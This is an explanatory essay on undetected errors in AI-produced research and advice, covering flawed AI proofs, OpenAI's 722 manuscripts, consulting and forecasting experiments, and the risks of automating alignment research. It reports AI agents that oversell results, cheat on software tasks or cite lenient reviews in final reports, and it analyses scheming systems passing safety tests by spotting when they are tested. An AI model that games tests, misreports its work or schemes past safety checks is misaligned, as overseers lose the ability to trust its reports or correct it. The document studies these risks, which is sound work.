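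More capable models also affect the other terms in the formula for harm. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* observes that people currently limit what AI systems can do and check their outputs, especially where a mistake would be serious. It predicts that companies will eventually run powerful AIs at massive scale with little supervision, because this will be very productive. The essay is about AIs that deliberately work against their developers, but honest mistakes also do more damage when a system acts on its own conclusions. A combined increase of one third in volume and average harm would cancel the gain in the opening example, and a company that bought a much better model would probably expand its use by more than that.

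### What will companies have reason to fix?

Developers know that undetected errors exist, even if they cannot identify each one, and they have a financial interest in reducing them. They also use AI for their own research, where a convincing false result can waste a lot of expensive computing. Greenblatt expects these pressures to bring fairly quick progress on problems that are easier to notice and measure. He is sceptical, though unsure, that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest.

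He thinks it matters how companies solve the problem for research on making AI more capable. He lists four possible routes and considers how much each would help with safety research that is hard to check.

| What companies might do | Effect on hard-to-check safety research |
|---|---|
| Collect good training data for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little, outside work that resembles ordinary machine learning research |
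| Concentrate on results that are easy to measure and train AIs to improve those | None |
| Develop ways to train AIs well on tasks where people mostly agree about quality | Helps with some of it, but far from enough to leave the work to AI |
| Rely on general methods for carrying good behaviour over to other tasks | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless the AIs are scheming |

Greenblatt's reasoning should also apply to other hard-to-check work, such as strategic advice. A company could presumably sell excellent programming agents by collecting data and improving whatever it can measure, without making its models' advice on a ten-year plan any more reliable. Greenblatt and Amodei agree that good generalisation would remove most of these errors in models that are not scheming, but they disagree about how much of it commercial development will deliver. Amodei says something close to it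 is already happening.

Companies' responses to customers' complaints could also make undetected errors more common. Greenblatt thinks companies are likely to train models on real users' tasks, partly to stop the overselling that users complain about. Such training would reward a model for work that succeeded, but it could also reward shortcuts that no user noticed.

In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are about harder tasks, as difficult for the models of 2027 as his own tasks were for the models he was using. He was more confident that AIs would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

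The evidence since then is mixed. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer false claims than GPT-5.5 in simulated everyday conversations but cheated unusually often on software tasks. Such cheating is relatively easy to detect and annoys paying customers, so commercial pressure ought to remove that kind of fault first. But these results came only three months into the forecast period and concern OpenAI's models, while most of Greenblatt's experience was with Anthropic's.

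He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on the tasks hardest to check, where experts often disagree and no program can test the result. With less confidence, he also expected them on tasks that are fairly hard to check and, in a subtler form, on easier ones. By April 2027, programmers will be able to tell whether AI agents still leave refactoring half done. The forecast about the hardest tasks will be more difficult to score because the experts judging the work will often disagree.

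## What do errors discovered late in research and strategy show?

The known cases of undetected AI errors are the ones that somebody eventually caught. They can show how errors get past checks, but not how many errors remain undetected. They are also a biased sample, because most come from work that interested an expert enough to read it closely.

### Proofs that looked right

Mathematics should be a good field for catching mistakes, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small unsolved problems from their own speciality, submodular maximisation. A submodular function has diminishing returns, so a second umbrella is worth less to a household than the first. Maximising one means choosing the most valuable collection of things within some limit, such as a budget. They supplied one or two related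 papers for each problem but did not share their own ideas about the answer. They thought a strong student could solve each one within a day.

GPT-5 nearly solved three of the five problems. On one of them, it derived a different result from the one Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured, and when they checked it, they found that their conjecture was false. Its proofs for the other two problems were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until a detailed examination revealed deep flaws. One of these two problems required combining results from two papers. On the other, GPT-5 proposed the same algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analysed it incorrectly. They had expected this problem to be easy too, and now have no clear conjecture about its answer.

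Feldman and Karbasi had set the problems themselves, but they missed the errors in the false proofs on a first reading. They found them on the second because they were testing the model and meant to check every step. A mathematician who only wanted to use the result might have stopped after the first reading. Checking took so long that Feldman and Karbasi tested only one model on five problems.

In one of the nearly correct proofs, GPT-5 used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, which it neither stated nor checked. The condition happens to be true in that proof, so the omission does no damage, but a reader who skims can't tell whether a gap like this makes a proof invalid.

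A developer can also mistake its own model's wrong proof for a correct one. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems that leading mathematicians had taken from their current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, but one proof it had previously been confident about turned out to be wrong.

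Other AI systems may not notice the error either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a review of number theory work on a quantity called the Manin constant. Systems built on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds. OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one, although it was running on an older model. Liu belongs to the group behind the tool and chose this as one of several examples, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it does show that the best models can miss an error many times in a row.

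### A physics paper that answered a different question

In late 2025, the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), appeared in *Physics Letters B*.

Standard quantum mechanics is linear, which means roughly that the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. Physicists have long asked whether a nonlinear version could be compatible with relativity. Hsu's paper uses an equation that follows a quantum state from one slice of spacetime to the next. If relativity holds, the final state must not depend on the choice of slices in between. The paper derives conditions for this and concludes that nonlinear theories violate them.

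Hsu's paper had passed several checks. *AI's First Physics Paper*, a blog post, describes his method, in which one AI proposes an idea and another criticises it until they agree after several rounds. Hsu states in the paper that he checked all aspects of it himself, and the journal then accepted it. In the paper's acknowledgements, he says that he used three AI models, mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. A referee reading these acknowledgements would not have learned that the central idea came from GPT-5. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, notes that Hsu explained the AI's role in a separate paper.

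Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, criticised the paper in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). At first he objected only that it was unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown in 1990 that nonlinear modifications of quantum mechanics allow signals to travel faster than light. He wrote that he had no reason to believe the paper was wrong. After looking more closely, he updated his post on 7 December with a more serious objection. He now argued that the paper's conditions test whether a theory is non-local, meaning that what happens in one place depends directly on what happens somewhere else. The conditions would therefore not detect a theory that was nonlinear but local, he wrote, and they detect theories that are both nonlinear and non-local only because those theories are non-local.

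If Oppenheim is right, the paper has the same kind of flaw as the mouse report. He accepts that the mathematics is technically correct, as the significance test in the mouse report was, but says it answers a different question from the one in the title. When he tried the paper on other AI models, Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 said that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the models pointed out that its conditions tested for the wrong thing.

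Hsu replied in the comments by asking what Oppenheim made of a nonlinear theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who seem to believe that it escapes the 1990 results. He wrote that this theory fails the conditions in Hsu's own paper, so the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He was willing to agree that the old results make nonlinear theories hard to construct, but thought the question was still worth examining with quantum field theory. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the paper was unnecessary, but it does not address the complaint that the conditions detect non-locality.

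In February 2026, a formal reply, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, went further and argued that the paper's central claim is false. It concluded that the equation still meets the slicing requirement with a nonlinear term, although cause and effect still break down. The two criticisms differ, and neither is final. Both came from specialists who worked through the argument themselves after publication, and one of them had missed the problem on his first reading.

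### Research that its own reviewers rejected

An AI can also do every technical step of a study properly and still produce bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine learning papers that had not yet been published. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference.

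One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering themselves. The original authors rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a score of 1.

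Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but abandoned them after testing them on small or hand-picked data. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap." A negative result like this could do lasting harm, because people who believed it would stop looking for a signal that exists.

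In other respects, this case counts against the idea that AI systems hide their failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that they had misrepresented their data. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding. Each agent repeatedly had its drafts reviewed by a copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper. The copy never recommended acceptance, and its last reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

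One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A client who read only those reports would have had a better impression of the papers than the reviews as a whole justified. It is also unclear how good the stricter reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

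The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The graders were unusually expert because they had already spent months on the same question. People who delegate research to an AI usually have not done the work themselves. Conference referees might not catch the errors either, since NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

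### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting results on 372 problems. Liu thinks many of them would be publishable in top journals if correct. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

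OpenAI withdrew three preprints within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions.

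Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its internal audit found the problems. In either case, neither the model nor OpenAI caught the error before publication.

All three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on the release. This is expected, but it is only weak evidence that the machine-checked results are more reliable, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, a single mistake would have had about a 58% chance of falling in the group without Lean proofs, which is larger. The better reason to trust the machine-checked results is that a computer has checked every step of their reasoning.

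Even then, the computer has checked only the Lean version, not the manuscript. OpenAI's earlier solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, also came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless, but people who studied the paper believing that a computer had checked it were mistaken.

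The Lean proofs are not easy to read either. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library and found that intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs longer, compared with 13% in the main library of Lean proofs, which people have built up over years. Intermediate claims normally help a reader follow an argument, but many of these served no purpose.

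Most of what is known so far about the results without a Lean version comes from people who have looked at small samples. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant and found only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean version.

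Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that OpenAI's own model had missed all of these mistakes. A mistake could be anything from an easily fixed slip to a flaw that invalidates the main result, so this does not show how many of the 11 conclusions are false. The sample is also small, and the result comes from the group that made the tool.

OpenAI's selection process could also have let errors into the collection. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI left out more than 3,600 of them. If the model had produced a wrong but plausible proof for that many problems, and the selection process had mistakenly let 1% through, about 36 of the 372 results would be false, or roughly one in ten. The real figure could be far lower, because the model may have reported that it had no proof for most of the problems it could not solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI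 to publish the unsolved problems too, which would give outsiders some idea of how strict the selection was.

Some errors may last a long time because nobody reads the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems, according to a colleague quoted by Infobae. Mathematicians are likely to check the results on famous problems line by line, but they may not check the rest until somebody needs them. By then, an error could have spread to other work, as the sign error did to two more manuscripts.

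### How often do people get it wrong?

Human research also contains mistakes that got past every check, and without some idea of how many, it is hard to say what AI has changed.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most demanding mathematics journals. People translated the papers' main statements into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for faults. The AI systems found nothing mathematically significant in 32 cases. In 7 cases, the paper had left out an assumption without which its theorem was false, and in the other 11, the translators had made a mistake.

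14% of these theorems were false as printed despite expert refereeing, and 22% of the translations were wrong despite human review. The missing assumptions were mostly trivial ones that a specialist would supply without noticing. They resemble the condition that GPT-5 left out in the *Gödel Test* and are very different from a flaw that makes a proof impossible to repair. The audit covered the theorems' statements, not their proofs, so the 14% cannot be compared with an error rate for AI-written proofs.

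People also make mistakes in the tests they write for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, to measure what models can do. Some of the problems turned out to contain errors and had to be corrected. While such errors remain, a model can lose marks for a right answer, and its developers may try to fix a fault it does not have.

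In experimental science, the best-known figures come from psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. This means that the field had relied for years on many results that it should have doubted, and that journals, referees and readers had not identified them. Some of the repeats could have failed by chance or because the two experiments differed, so nearly two thirds of the original results were not necessarily wrong.

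Psychology's record supports both sides of the argument about AI. Researchers eventually repeated the studies, which shows that a field can correct itself. But the correction may take years and a special effort, even when the experiments are fairly cheap to rerun. Human researchers have also written many mistaken reports like the one the mouse laboratory would have produced.

### Does AI raise or lower the total?

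Fabricated references are among the few errors whose frequency has been measured over time. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*, a page of recent reports, describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose about tenfold in a little over two years, and it rose fastest in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

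AI seems the best explanation for the rise, since language models are known for inventing references, but the timing does not prove it. Invented references are among the easiest errors to check in a paper because anyone can look up a title, yet authors, referees and editors let them through. Errors in the analysis take far more work to find, so the same people probably missed some of those too. However, nobody has measured errors of analysis over the same period, and they may not have risen at the same rate.

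AI can also remove errors, including old ones. The faults in the *Annals* papers went undetected until AI systems checked for them, and GPT-5 refuted a conjecture that two specialists believed. The audit of fabricated references used AI to separate invented citations from badly formatted ones.

AI reviewers seem to be much better at finding some kinds of error than others. They can find a missing assumption or a false reference by comparing a text with a definition or a database. To find the error in Hsu's paper, the models needed to check whether its conditions matched its subject, and they did not. Oppenheim saw a similar failure with a human-written physics paper in *Nature*, which he and his colleagues believe contains at least two significant mistakes. A model could not find the mistakes even when he told it they existed, but when he showed it the critique, it agreed that the paper was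 fatally flawed. These were models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The total number of undetected errors also depends on how much people publish. If AI doubles the number of papers in a field and the error rate stays the same, AI reviewers would have to catch half of the errors that people miss to keep the total from rising. That seems achievable for errors that AI reviewers find easily, but less likely where the AI that wrote a paper and the AI that reviews it tend to overlook the same things. On present evidence, AI has very probably increased the number of false references and has certainly corrected some mathematics, but nobody knows whether it has added more errors than it has removed across science as a whole.

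### Why a poor plan can look sound afterwards

A false theorem remains false, so a careful reader can find the error at any time. A business strategy is harder to judge even when its results are in, partly because luck affects those results.

Suppose good plans succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, and companies adopt 100 of each. Sixty good plans and 40 poor ones will succeed. Two fifths of the successes will come from poor plans, and no one will be able to tell which from the results alone.

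A record of past results would help only if it were very long. If a company wanted to know whether its AI adviser's plans succeed 60% or 40% of the time, it would need the results of about 65 plans to have a 95% chance of getting the answer right. A firm that makes one major strategic decision a year would need about 65 years to collect those results, and it would have replaced the AI many times by then.

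A strategy's results also have other causes. A plan to open 20 shops may do well because a competitor went bankrupt, or badly because interest rates rose. To allow for this, managers often compare their company with similar ones, which works as long as the others did something different. If many companies take advice from the same AI model, they may make the same mistake in the same year, and then all of them will look average.

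The hardest errors to see are those where a company turns down the better option. Imagine the mouse laboratory has money to develop one of two drugs, and its AI recommends the first, which sells reasonably well. The second would have helped three times as many patients, but nobody ever makes it, so there is no failure to investigate. If the AI had recommended a drug that did not work, the clinical trials would have exposed the mistake.

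This asymmetry could also shape the advice. If a company judges its AI by how adopted plans turn out, it will penalize the AI for recommending a plan that fails but not for rejecting one that would have worked. An AI trained or chosen this way would tend to become too cautious, and its record would look excellent. Human advisers have the same incentive, but a board may have watched a human adviser work for years and have some sense of what she tends to miss.

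A board can still check strategic advice by asking whether it got the facts right, considered the obvious alternatives and reached a conclusion that follows from its figures. How well this works depends on whether people can tell good reasoning from reasoning that is merely well presented.

### Experiments on AI advice

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. About half worked on developing and marketing a new product, a task GPT-4 was good at, and those who used it worked faster and produced better results.

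The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands it should invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed the problem to have a right answer that GPT-4 would tend to miss, because the spreadsheet was misleading unless read together with the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction.

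Graders also scored how well the consultants argued for their recommendations. Those who used GPT-4 scored higher, even when their recommendations were wrong. A client who judged the advice by how well it was argued would therefore have preferred the GPT-4 group, which was wrong more often.

The 2023 figures don't show how often AI would mislead consultants today. A current system would probably read the interviews and the spreadsheet together, and the researchers deliberately picked a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. The result about the graders is probably less dated, because it concerns how people judge a well-written argument. The experiment was possible only because the problem had a known answer, which a real client's problem would not have.

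Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. In 2025, *Harvard Business Review* published *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, which describes an experiment in which managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. They then either discussed their forecasts with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and could revise them. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the discussion group. The experiment is weak evidence about forecasting in general because it covered one share over a short period. If the price had risen sharply that month, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate.

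A trial with small businesses in Kenya came closer to measuring real outcomes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs an AI adviser based on GPT-4 and then tracked how their businesses did. On average, the advice made no clear difference. Businesses that were doing well before the trial improved, while those that were struggling did worse than similar businesses without the adviser. The researchers could detect this harm only by comparing many businesses that had the adviser with many that did not. Struggling owners could not have discovered it from their own accounts, because a few bad months are normal for a struggling business.

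That method suits small decisions that hundreds of people make at about the same time. It is harder to apply to strategic decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor, enter a country or abandon a line of research. Researchers would have to assign AI advice at random to many organisations, persuade them to follow it and wait perhaps ten years for the results, by which time the AI would be out of date. Experiments so far have covered exercises with a known answer, forecasts that come due within weeks and the everyday running of small firms. There is hardly any evidence on whether AI advice improves the outcomes of large decisions that an organisation makes only once.

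## Why is alignment research a hard case?

A company can usually recover from bad strategic advice, but alignment researchers worry about a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. Developers might release an AI system far more capable than themselves, with goals of its own, because they wrongly believed research had shown it to be safe. AI systems already do some alignment research, and AI companies may eventually leave most of it to them.

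### The plan

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain. Developers first build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then work with human researchers to align the next, somewhat more capable generation. If the evidence suggests that the new agents are safe enough, developers deploy them to work on aligning their own successors. People do less of the work each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. The hope is that each step is small enough for one generation to manage, all the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

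The plan's main attraction is speed. Carlsmith thinks that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work, and that human researchers are too few and too slow to do it while AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. He wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence without help could also build this more modest system, then use it to help with the rest.

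Bowkis and colleagues examine a failure in which the agents are not scheming and their research looks convincing, but it contains unnoticed errors, and the developers confidently deploy a misaligned system. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An early agent could scheme and sabotage the research, or people and agents might both fail to find a way to align the next generation, though the developers would then at least know that they were stuck.

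### Slop instead of scheming

John Wentworth doubts that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and he thinks this kind of failure is much more likely than sabotage. His *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) describes what he considers the median route to disaster. A laboratory builds an AI of roughly human ability and asks it how to align superintelligence. The AI's answer is slop that looks fine at first glance. The safety team cannot test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone, and it has not learned from weaker systems what a real solution would look like. The team believes it has solved the problem, and the laboratory goes ahead.

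Proving that the AI was honest would not prevent this outcome. In one of Wentworth's variations, researchers examine the AI with clever tools and conclude that it is not scheming, but its solution still does not work. In another, they ask it to attack its own proposal. It gives them reassuring arguments with subtle flaws, because an argument that persuades these particular people is much easier to find than a solution. Other variations have little to do with the AI, such as one in which a large organisation simplifies a good solution until it stops working.

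Wentworth offers a story and a list of variations, not a calculation. He accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but believes most of the danger lies elsewhere. He acknowledged in the comments that he had not argued strongly for his view that scheming would be unlikely or relatively easy to fix. His story is therefore a good reason not to treat the absence of scheming as proof of safety, but only a weak reason to think slop is the more likely cause of failure.

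### The argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. Their first premise is that automated alignment research aims to produce an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe, which they define as not scheming. The assessment could be a formal document, a collection of test results or one person's judgement.

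A good assessment has to be calibrated. If an assessor gives each of 100 systems a 5% chance of scheming, about five of them should turn out to be scheming. To justify deployment, the estimated risk must also be low. A calibrated estimate of 40% would be useful but would not be enough. People can check a weather forecaster's calibration against many days of weather. They will have far fewer new AI systems to check an assessor against, and one bad outcome could be too many. If the new system will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next generation of systems.

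The second premise is that researchers can measure safety only through proxies, because they cannot give a powerful AI a real opportunity to cause serious harm and see what it does. They test whether it answers honestly, examine its internal activity, and try out techniques on weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful AI, which is a fuzzy task that people may do badly. Progress in making AI more capable is easier to measure, because a benchmark score is usually close to what the developers want.

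Proxies may work less well on more capable systems than they do on today's models. Bowkis and colleagues observe that today's models often reveal misalignment by writing down their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive. A more capable system would have more ways to misbehave, and researchers would have to think of each one before they could test for it.

Errors can enter individual results. For example, an agent might report that a new training method makes models honest when it has only taught them to recognise honesty tests. If agents also invent the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure affects every study that uses it. Errors can also enter when somebody combines the results. Ten correct papers can support a false conclusion if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

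Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot:

- **Training for approval.** Training on reviewers' verdicts removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which could give a test away in places no reviewer would check.
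- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Different models trained with the same reward model can inherit its biases.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** If people cannot follow the reasoning behind a solution, they cannot find the error in it.

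Some of these five reasons are stronger than others. Experiments support the concern about training for approval, at least in small models. Unfamiliar mistakes are less worrying once somebody has seen a few, because reviewers can add them to a checklist. Arguments beyond human understanding are still a prediction. We can't estimate from any of the five how many more errors reviewers would miss in AI research than in human research.

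The last premise is that alignment researchers cannot rely on later work to correct their errors, as researchers in other fields often can. An overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. This premise is weak for present systems, which developers can usually withdraw and retrain when they misbehave, but much stronger for a system that could prevent them from doing so. Even then, later research could correct many individual results before deployment, so the premise matters most for errors that survive into the final assessment.

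Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. Training them on people's approval would not be enough. Scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge unaided, might provide better training signals. Developers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent has learned only how models behave in those tests. To confirm that the skill has carried over, developers would need some way to judge the new designs.

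Dario Amodei claims that models' skills already carry over to unverifiable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues are not persuaded, because the fuzzy tasks that models do well, such as writing, are ones that people can judge.

### How much do ten passed tests prove?

Correct results can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose that, before any testing, a new AI system has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Agents devise ten tests. A safe system always passes them, and a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing each one.

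If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten (0.5¹⁰). Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the chance that a system with ten passes is scheming is

(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume the system cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, and in that case a scheming system will behave well in every test. Its chance of passing all ten is now 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024), or about 0.201. The chance that a system with ten passes is scheming becomes

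0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

An assessor who overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, even though every test result was correct, and more tests of the same kind would do little to correct the estimate.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if tests are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
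| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

A different kind of test would help much more. If five tests depended on one assumption and five on another, unrelated one, and each assumption had a 20% chance of being false, there would be about a 5% chance that a model that passed all ten was scheming.

The result depends almost entirely on the 20% chance that the assumption is false. If that chance were 1%, the risk after ten passes would be about 1%, and if it were 40%, the risk would be 29%. A safe system would pass all ten times whether or not the assumption was true, so the assessor cannot use the passes to work out which figure is right. Somebody has to estimate it, and experts may disagree.

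The calculation also makes the problem look easier than it is in practice, because it specifies the shared assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but other connections do not show up when papers are compared in pairs. Similarly, the result of one fair coin toss does not help predict the result of another or whether the two will match, but both results together determine whether they match. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

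Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace. But if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its judgement about which ones mattered.

### Would people be so easily convinced?

Some readers of the paper doubted that assessors would be this naive. One commenter argued that people discount work from a source they do not fully trust. If they knew that AI research contained slop but could not tell where, they might learn no more from millions of AI papers than from thousands of human ones. Wasted effort would then be the main problem, and false confidence a smaller one.

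In the example, such a person would allow for the 20% and report a risk of 17%. This would be a good assessment, but it would not justify deployment, and more papers of the same kind would not improve it. The developers would be stuck and would know it, which is a much better way to fail. But the assessor still has to choose the right discount, and a company eager to release a product may be tempted to choose a small one.

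Another commenter, who verifies AI systems that operate in the physical world, thought the paper overstated how much of the work is uncheckable. The commenter argued that engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and add new ones as they find them. This would turn part of a vague judgement about safety into something people can count. The commenter conceded that this method would not help with combining connected evidence, or with a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

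A third objection was that the paper is too optimistic about better ways of combining evidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the commenter wrote, analysts estimated the correlation between mortgage losses from data covering a period when house prices had only risen. Each model looked reasonable on its own, but they all failed at once when prices fell. Combining the same data more cleverly would probably not have prevented this, because the data contained no fall in prices. Alignment research may likewise need outsiders who question what everyone has chosen to measure.

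Another person expected automated alignment research to produce a whole new theory of intelligence, and thought the criticisms might not apply to that. A theory with formal proofs would be easier to check in some respects. But people would still have to judge whether its assumptions described the AI system in question, which could be as difficult as any judgement in the original plan.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

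Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Much of the research is experimental, and he counts this part as normal science, which he thinks people judge fairly well. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to make the rest easier to judge. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, improve the tools for examining models' internal activity, and study when good behaviour on checkable tasks predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

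He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. He also expects companies that want AI to develop drugs or plan business strategies to face many of the same difficulties in judging its work, and to pay to overcome them. But he thinks mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment research, and that the solutions could arrive too late if AI starts improving itself quickly.

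Automated experiments could also produce evidence of danger, which is easier to check than evidence of safety. If an agent finds a situation in which a model lies, people can reproduce the lie without trusting the agent.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the hardest step in a safety case is combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and he accepts that this makes the case at least partly conceptual. They disagree more about how far good experiments can make up for weak judgement at that step. His proposal to improve the methods of judgement first is sensible, but the experiments for this need known answers to score against, and he admits that such answers are scarcer in conceptual work.

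### Automated researchers at work

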